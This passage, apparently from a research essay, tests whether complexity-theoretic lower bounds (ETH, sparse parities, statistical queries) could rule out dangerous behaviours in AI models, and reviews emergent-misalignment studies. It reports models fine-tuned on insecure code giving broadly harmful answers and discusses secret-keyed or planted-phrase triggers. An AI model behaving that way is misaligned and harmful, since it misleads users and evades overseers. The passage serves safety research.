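None of these bounds would have ruled out a dangerous behaviour in a frontier model, even if ETH and SETH had been true. With n = s = 1,000 and the unknown constants set to 1, the bound for decision trees is about 9 × 10^9 steps, and it does not apply to a learner that outputs a neural network. For k = 10, 2^√k is about 9. With 10^13 examples, the quadratic bound is 10^26 steps, the whole reference budget, but it mainly concerns kernel methods, which compare training examples in pairs, and language models do not train that way.

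ETH also has an unspecified constant. Its original form, as described in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), requires only that some positive c exists. If c were 0.001, 2^(cn) would equal 2 at n = 1,000.

A lower bound can still be true even if the argument for it fails. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT helps with another problem only if that problem can be translated into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of problems that appear not to translate this way. Several network problems require the chosen points to form a connected group, and the natural way to express this requirement takes on the order of n log n variables, which is too many for the new algorithms to run in 2^o(n) time.

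The same difficulty is worse for noisy parities. A direct translation needs about n extra variables for each example to track the running parity. With n examples that makes about n² variables, and for n = 1,000 the bound on the time to solve the new formula is far above the 2^1,000 steps of exhaustive search. The refutation therefore gives no obvious way to learn noisy parities faster. It does weaken the case for trusting such conjectures, because theorists had believed ETH for more than 25 years on similar evidence, namely that everyone who had tried to find a faster algorithm had failed.

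Many ETH-based bounds still hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, under an older hypothesis from 1990 that Brunner and colleagues propose as a replacement for ETH. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any positive constant ε, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. For 3-SAT on planar layouts, for instance, ETH ruled out any running time of 2^(o(√n)), while the older hypothesis rules out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)). At n = 1,000,000, an ε of 0.05 would change 2^1,000 to 2^501. The older hypothesis does not distinguish between exponents that differ only by logarithmic factors, so bounds that depend on such factors, such as n^(log log s), need separate checking.

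Statistical query bounds would hold even if P equalled NP, because they do not assume that any computation is hard. A learner who could solve 3-SAT instantly would need just as many queries, since it would still lack information about the hidden set. Raz's memory bound would also hold if P equalled NP.

### The new 3-SAT algorithms at finite sizes

Trying every choice of values for 100 variables takes 2^100, or 1.3 × 10^30, steps. The best earlier method takes about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, which is 4 × 10^11 at n = 100. To compare the new algorithms with these figures, one might set their unknown constants to 1. The result depends on which summary of the running time one uses:

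| Formula | Value at n = 100 |
|---|---|
| 2^(n log log n / √(log n)), for all formulas | 8 × 10^31 |
| exp(n/√(log n)), a rough summary | 2 × 10^20 |
| 2^(n/√(log n)), when clauses are proportional to variables | 5 × 10^11 |

The first is in Brunner and colleagues' paper, with base-2 logarithms. The second is in Aaronson (2026), read here with natural logarithms. The third is in Strassle (2026), *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, also with base-2 logarithms. Depending on the choice, the new algorithms look worse than exhaustive search or about as good as the best earlier method.

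Majdoddin has since made the real constants clearer by calculating the sizes at which the leading terms of the new running times fall below those of the best earlier methods. These are minimum sizes, because the calculation leaves out the smaller terms.

| Algorithm | Formulas | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | As many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | As many clauses as variables | About 2^420 clauses |
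| Anthropic's, as published | All 3-SAT | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | All 3-SAT | About 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables (estimate) |
| OpenAI's main algorithm | All 3-SAT | At least 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables |

The last row uses a calculation by Stefan Szeider, who found that OpenAI's main algorithm is exhaustive search below that size. Even 2^420 is about 10^126, far more clauses than anyone could write down. At n = 100, the best way to solve 3-SAT is the same as it was before October 2026.

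The crossover points are so large because Anthropic's algorithm needs a much larger formula for each reduction in running time. The algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares some bits, and then merges groups of nodes. The running time is 2 to the power of a fraction of the number of shared bits. Each extra level of merging lowers that fraction by at most about 30%, but requires at least the square of the previous number of nodes. In one of Majdoddin's versions, the fraction starts at 0.5 with 2^7 nodes. Six levels lower it to 0.088, which is low enough to beat earlier methods, but the network then needs about 2^2,474 nodes. The formula must have roughly the ninth power of that number of clauses, or 2^22,264.

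Majdoddin's best version lowers the published exponent of 33,858 by a factor of about 80. But Majdoddin also proves that any algorithm that merges nodes in the same grid-like way, however good its constants, gains nothing on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, again counting only the leading terms.

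## Choosing n and k for a behaviour

The safety argument's invented example uses n = 100 and k = 10, but nobody has measured either number for a real behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice only to certain users. The value of n depends on what counts as an input bit, and k is the number of those bits the model must combine before it gets any signal.

### What counts as an input bit

The most literal choice for n is the number of bits in the text, which is up to 280,000 for one of Microsoft's pre-training sequences. But a model that has already trained on a trillion tokens doesn't have to learn a new behaviour from raw bits. It can build the behaviour from internal features that respond to topics, tones and kinds of request.

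Researchers find such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used one with 2.1 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders with between 131,000 and 262,000 features on four open models. Whoever builds an autoencoder chooses how many features it has, so these counts are partly a matter of convenience.

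Smaller values of n are just as defensible. The open model that Nadaf (2026) studies in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* passes 5,120 numbers per token from layer to layer. Most features also have nothing to do with any one behaviour. Wang and colleagues narrowed their 2.1 million features to 1,000 that became more active after fine-tuning on harmful data, then to the ten that most strongly controlled the model's misbehaviour.

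| What counts as a bit | n | Number of sets of six | Largest k within the reference budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that control one behaviour | 10 | 210 | No limit |
| Features that fine-tuning made more active | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 10 |
| Numbers passed between layers | 5,120 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 8 |
| Features in a small autoencoder | 131,000 | 7.0 × 10^27 | 5 |
| Bits in a pre-training sequence | 280,000 | 6.7 × 10^29 | 5 |
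| Features in the GPT-4o autoencoder | 2.1 million | 1.2 × 10^35 | 4 |

A six-bit parity is trivial in the first row and far beyond the reference run in the last. The choice of bits also changes k. Whether a user is asking for medical advice depends on thousands of bits of text, but if a model already has a feature that detects such requests, k is 1. The relevant n and k are therefore counted over the features a network has when it starts to learn the behaviour, and they change during training.

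The calculations below use n = 1,000 and k = 10, which gives 2.6 × 10^23 candidate sets, about one sixtieth of the reference budget. The comparison assumes uniformly random data with no signal from smaller groups of bits. Natural data usually departs from these conditions, and each departure can greatly reduce the computation needed.

### Credit for partial answers

A hidden parity is hard to find because identifying nine of its ten bits scores no better than identifying none. If training also rewards the parities of pairs, however, a learner can build the ten-bit parity in nine steps, each combining two bits or earlier results. At each step it searches for a pair among the 1,000 input bits and at most eight earlier results, about 5 × 10^5 candidates. The nine steps together have about 4.5 million candidates, 6 × 10^16 times fewer than the direct search.

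Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a measure of how much such intermediate targets help. They write the target as a sum of parities and put the terms in whatever order keeps the additions smallest. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term then adds. For example,

z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇

has a leap of 4, because the first term adds one bit, the second adds two and the third adds four. A ten-bit parity on its own has a leap of 10.

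They conjecture that an ordinary fully connected network needs about n^(leap−1) fresh examples, or about n if the leap is 1, up to logarithmic factors. The conjecture assumes a fixed number of hidden bits and random starting weights that favour no input direction, and it allows rare exceptions. A version has been proved for two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on certain functions of Gaussian inputs. The next table applies the conjecture to n = 1,000 with all constants set to 1.

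| Parities in the target | Leap | Candidate sets over all steps | Examples, by the conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 bits | 10 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 10^27 |
| The first 5, and all 10 | 5 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 10^12 |
| The first 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 2 | 2.5 × 10^6 | 1,000 |
| The first 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A single intermediate term halfway along reduces the number of examples needed from far beyond the range of current runs to well within it. In one experiment, a network of 300 neurons learned a target on 100 bits that combined parities of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 hidden bits. It found the first bit in roughly n steps, each group of four in roughly n³, and the last five in roughly n⁴, which is 10^8. For a 14-bit parity with no intermediate terms, the same conjecture gives 10^26 steps.

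After a network finds the hidden bits, it may still have to learn how the target depends on them. If a target reveals its bits one by one and then adds the parity of all of them, the network still has to compute that parity. The number of possible patterns grows from 1,024 for ten bits to about 10^15 for fifty.

Language models can get intermediate targets from text that includes reasoning steps. Kim and Suzuki (2025) study this case in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, using a one-layer transformer designed to make two-bit parities easy to compute. For a parity of k bits, where k is a power of 2, the training data includes the k−1 intermediate pairwise results, and the model sees the correct earlier results at each step. They prove that slightly more than n² examples are then enough to learn the parity in a single gradient update. With the constant set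 to 1, that is a little over a million examples at n = 1,000.

They also trained the model on 64-bit inputs with k = 32, using 100,000 examples. There are 1.8 × 10^18 candidate sets but only about 97,000 candidate pairs over all 31 steps. The model learned the parity when it was given the correct intermediate results as inputs, but learned nothing without intermediate targets. It also failed when it had the targets but had to work from its own earlier answers, because early mistakes carried into every later step. Filtering out unreliable steps solved this problem.

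Kim and Suzuki prove a lower bound for training without intermediate targets, but it is very weak at this size. With n^(11+ε) examples, and errors chosen by an adversary, the learner needs more than about n^(ε/4) gradient queries. For n = 64 and ε = 4, a learner with 10^27 examples needs more than about 64 queries. The failure in the experiment is much stronger evidence of difficulty than the theorem.

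In reinforcement learning, partial credit determines how often a model earns any reward. In the 16-step parity task of Amani and colleagues, a random answer in the right format is fully correct once in 2^16 (65,536) attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning stayed at the 0.1 reward given for format alone. If the model receives all but the last step of a solution, a random guess at that step is right half the time. When the revealed part of the solution shrank as the model's average reward rose, the model learned the whole task in under 700 iterations. An earlier method that revealed parts of solutions without adjusting to the model's progress reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

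These hints require complete written solutions, which a developer doesn't have for a behaviour that nobody intends. But unintended behaviours can earn partial credit in other ways. A model that flatters users slightly may earn slightly higher ratings than one that doesn't, and a model that flatters them skilfully may earn higher ratings still. Anyone who assigns such a behaviour a leap of 10 has to argue that no version with fewer than ten ingredients earns any credit.

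### Uneven inputs

The count of 2.6 × 10^23 also depends on the bits being uniformly random. If the bits were instead independent but each +1 three times out of four, each would average 0.5 on the ±1 scale. Multiplying the label by one of the hidden bits leaves the parity of the other nine, which averages 0.5^9, or about 0.0020. If the label and the bit were independent, their product would average 0.5^11, or about 0.0005. The difference of about 0.0015 appears only for hidden bits. Sampling noise falls to a fifth of this difference after about 9 million examples, so 10^6 to 10^7 examples are enough to identify the hidden bits one at a time.

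The signal is μ^(k−1)(1−μ²), where μ is the average of each bit. For k = 10, it depends strongly on μ:

| Average of each bit, μ | Share of +1s | Signal from a hidden bit | Examples for a signal five times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1 × 10^−9 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 5 × 10^−7 | 1 × 10^14 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 2 × 10^−5 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.0015 | 9 million |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.07 | 900 |

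When the bits are +1 just 60% of the time, 10^14 tokens would be about enough if every token counted as an example. The total number of bits hardly matters, because the learner tests each bit separately. Large values of k are still hard. For k = 30 and μ = 0.5, the same calculation gives about 10^19 examples.

Learned features are much more uneven than any row of this table. In the autoencoder that Vetter and colleagues use for a Llama model, 64 of the 131,000 features are active on each token. If the features were independent and equally common, two or more of any ten would be active together on only about one token in 90,000. The parity of the ten would then almost always match whether any of them is active, which a network can learn one feature at a time. This estimate is rough because real features are correlated and vary in frequency, but it suggests that uniform random bits are a poor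 model of what a language model works with.

### Smaller classes

Prior knowledge makes a behaviour easier to learn by excluding candidates. If earlier training has narrowed the possibilities to 50 of the 1,000 features, there are only about 10^10 possible sets of ten. If it has identified nine of the ten, 991 candidates remain for the tenth.

The class of k-bit parities is also small when k is close to n. For n = 1,000 and k = 998, it has 499,500 members, one for each pair of omitted bits. For k = 1,000, the only member is the parity of all the bits, so a statistical query learner that knows the class can output it without making any queries. The counting argument therefore doesn't show that this parity is hard to learn.

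Ordinary training can still fail on the full parity. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that the outcome depends on the starting weights. If each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1, a two-layer network can learn the full parity in one step of gradient descent. With a suitable activation function, on the order of n² neurons are enough, or about a million at n = 1,000. With Gaussian starting weights, a network of polynomial size does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. That result assumes the correlation loss and noisy gradients.

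A small class thus removes one reason to expect difficulty but does not guarantee success. The proof of failure concerns one fixed function. It shows that training fails if the network's initial gradient for that function is close enough to its gradient for random labels. However, the theorem covers only particular kinds of random starting weights, not those of a pre-trained model.

### Behaviours that could keep a large k

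Some behaviours would have none of these advantages. One example is a model that does harm only when an odd number of 20 particular features are present, where the 20 are an arbitrary choice from 1,000 features that are each present half the time. No smaller group of features predicts the harm, and nobody has written down the list. There are 3.4 × 10^41 candidate sets, which is 2 × 10^16 times the reference budget and more than the margin borrowed from RSA key lengths requires. A trigger that depends on a secret key would be at least as hard to discover by accident, provided the key never appears in the training data. Such obstacles have stopped real training runs, including Kim and Suzuki's model without intermediate targets and the reinforcement learning that stayed at 0.1.

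An arbitrary conjunction, in which the model acts only if all of the chosen features are present, is a weaker example. Ten features that are each present half the time occur together once in 1,024 inputs. Because all ten are present whenever the model acts, about 25,000 labelled examples are enough to identify them. Fifty such features would occur together about once in 10^15 inputs, so a run of 10^14 tokens would probably never contain the combination. The model would then have no data about the behaviour and could not learn it from labels, which is clear without a theorem about queries. If somebody planted the trigger in the training text as a fixed phrase, the phrase could act as a single feature.

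So the bound is most secure for behaviours that depend on an arbitrary secret, and these seem the least likely to arise by accident. Nothing in training favours a 20-feature checksum unless the data rewards it. A malicious developer could reward it, but could also supply the intermediate steps or set the weights by hand. The behaviours that safety researchers usually worry about, such as deception and seeking power, are useful in many situations and appear throughout human writing, so it is doubtful that k is large for them.

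### Broad misalignment from 6,000 examples

A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues shows that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

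The training set contained no examples of how to answer the unrelated questions, so the model had no labels from which to learn a hard function on them. It must instead have changed how it used something that pre-training had already built.

A single feature can be enough to produce the effect. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with 6,000 examples in each of several fields, such as health and car maintenance, and found that one feature, a "toxic persona", controlled it most strongly. Adding this feature to the activity of the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned versions reduced it. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, although a reward carries much less information than a written answer. A search for one feature among 2.1 million is negligible for any training run.

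Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples each of harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight questions were misaligned. In one model, strengthening a single feature without fine-tuning made 62% of answers misaligned. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect, and only about a fifth of the features the researchers selected for their meaning did.

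These sizes leave little room for a large k. The Llama model in this experiment has 8 billion parameters, so even if fine-tuning had changed all of them, 5,400 examples would give a query budget of about 4 × 10^13. That covers pairs among 131,000 features but not triples. (Counting every token of an answer as an example would raise the budget, though probably not by enough to add more than one or two features.)

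Nadaf looked for the relevant structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read identical answers, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Within the model's 5,120 dimensions, he found small sets of directions that largely overlapped across four unrelated fields. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to 45.4%. But blocking them also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, and all the results come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

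Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as presenting advice as code, roughly halved the effect. The directions that produce misalignment were similar across advice datasets but nearly unrelated between medical advice and insecure code.

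The disagreement matters less than it might seem for choosing n and k, because neither account requires the model to discover a hidden combination of features. On Li and colleagues' account, fine-tuning spreads a behaviour to prompts that the model already represents as similar. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise find that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicts how well aligned its answers are afterwards.

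In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it consistently after training on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect usually appeared late in training, so stopping early avoided it while keeping, on average, 93% of what the model had learned about the task. Vetter and colleagues saw it in much smaller models, perhaps because they trained mostly on advice, which is closer to the test questions than code is.

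Its dependence on the number of trainable weights is also hard to reconcile with a large search. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the effect appears abruptly in Qwen2.5 models between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and the effect fell close to zero as they raised the adapter's rank 64-fold, which raised the number of trainable weights by the same factor. More trainable weights give a larger query budget, so if the number of queries had been the limit, the larger adapters should have made the behaviour easier to learn.

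Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. On their benchmark, which has 3,202 test items and eight kinds of misbehaviour, two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. They consider it an open question why such narrow training has such broad effects.

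Premise 1 of the safety argument, that the dangerous behaviour requires a function from a hard class, is nevertheless false for this behaviour in the models that show it. Someone who modelled broad malice as a complicated function of a prompt's bits could have calculated an enormous lower bound, but a few thousand examples about something else would still have produced the behaviour. The experiments do not show that every dangerous behaviour is this easy to learn. Emergent misalignment is crude and easy to notice, and a behaviour that stays hidden except in precisely chosen circumstances may need more examples. But Domingues and colleagues cite work in which models passed standard tests after attempted remedies but still misbehaved in certain contexts, so a hidden behaviour does not necessarily require a large k.

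### A hard class that may not contain the target

A much broader argument from hardness has the same weakness. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that nobody can feasibly produce human-like AI by learning from data. In their formal problem, the learner receives samples of situations and how people behave in them. It must find a program, no longer than a given length, whose behaviour is appropriate noticeably more often than chance. They prove that a fast general method for this problem would also solve the NP-hard learning problem of distinguishing data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts much better than chance.

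The proof assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithm, and the refutation of ETH does not refute that assumption. Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), accepts that the general problem is hard but objects to applying that result to human behaviour. The theorem applies to learners that must succeed on every distribution of situations and behaviours. Human behaviour has a particular distribution, and the proof gives no reason to think it is one of the hard ones.

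A method that works for every distribution has to work even when appropriate behaviour is a sparse parity, such as the parity of 500 hidden bits out of 1,000. People usually respond to similar situations in similar ways, and they explain their reasons, so their behaviour offers many of the partial clues that a parity of uniformly random bits lacks.

Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the inductive biases of a particular learning system, meaning its tendency to find some functions more easily than others. The definition would have to exclude easy distributions but still describe what people do. A proof about a dangerous behaviour would likewise have to specify the function, the data and the features the model already has, and then prove that this particular combination is hard to learn.
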